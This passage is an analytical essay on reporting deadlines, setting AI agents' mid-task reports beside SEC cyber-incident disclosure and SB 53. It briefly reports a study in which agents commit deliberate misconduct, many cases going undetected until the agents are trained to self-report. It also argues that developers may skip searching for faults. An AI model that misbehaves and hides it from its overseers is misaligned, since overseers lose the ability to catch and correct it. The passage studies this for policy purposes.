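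The closest result to mid-task reporting is in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026). The researchers trained agents to file a report while misbehaving, which cut undetected cases from 56 to 6 percent for GPT-4.1, with almost no false alarms. The training targets deliberate misconduct, so it doesn't show that an agent would report an ordinary obstacle promptly.

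### What early reports cost

An agent that must report every suspicion will raise many false alarms. Suppose it has 12 suspicions during a task, two of which turn out to be real, and each message takes 15 minutes of the overseer's time. Reporting all 12 immediately takes three hours. If the agent first spends half an hour checking each suspicion, it sends only two messages but reports each real problem half an hour later. If each hour of delay adds an hour of rework per real problem, the total is 90 minutes. If it adds three hours of rework, the total is three and a half hours, and the agent should report immediately. A single deadline for all problems is therefore a poor rule for agents. SB 53 at least has a 24-hour deadline for some incidents as well as a 15-day one.

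Too many reports can also hide the important ones. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, makes this argument about company filings generally in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), a group of financial trade associations asks the SEC to rescind the cyber rule and rely on its general disclosure requirements. Banks also object that a public report shows attackers that a company is weakened, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. They would prefer to tell only their regulators, in confidence. That would avoid alerting attackers, but investors might not hear of a serious attack.

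Early reports are often incomplete. River Financial filed one under the SEC's cyber rule on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times in the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*. This drawback seems acceptable if readers know that the first report is provisional. The SEC's staff accept a first report that omits the full impact if the company adds it later. The same arrangement would suit agents, which could send a one-line warning before working out the cause.

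The most worrying drawback is that senders may stop looking for problems. A deadline that starts at discovery never starts for a developer that leaves its old test records unread. Suppose a developer gains 3 from finding and fixing a fault early but loses 5 by having to report it. Each fault it finds then leaves it 2 worse off, so it does better not to search. Halving the loss from reporting for developers that come forward would make the search worthwhile. This is an argument for treating them more leniently than developers whose faults are exposed by others. A regulator could instead require the search, or have an outsider do it, as when the UK's AI Security Institute detected one of OpenAI's incidents.
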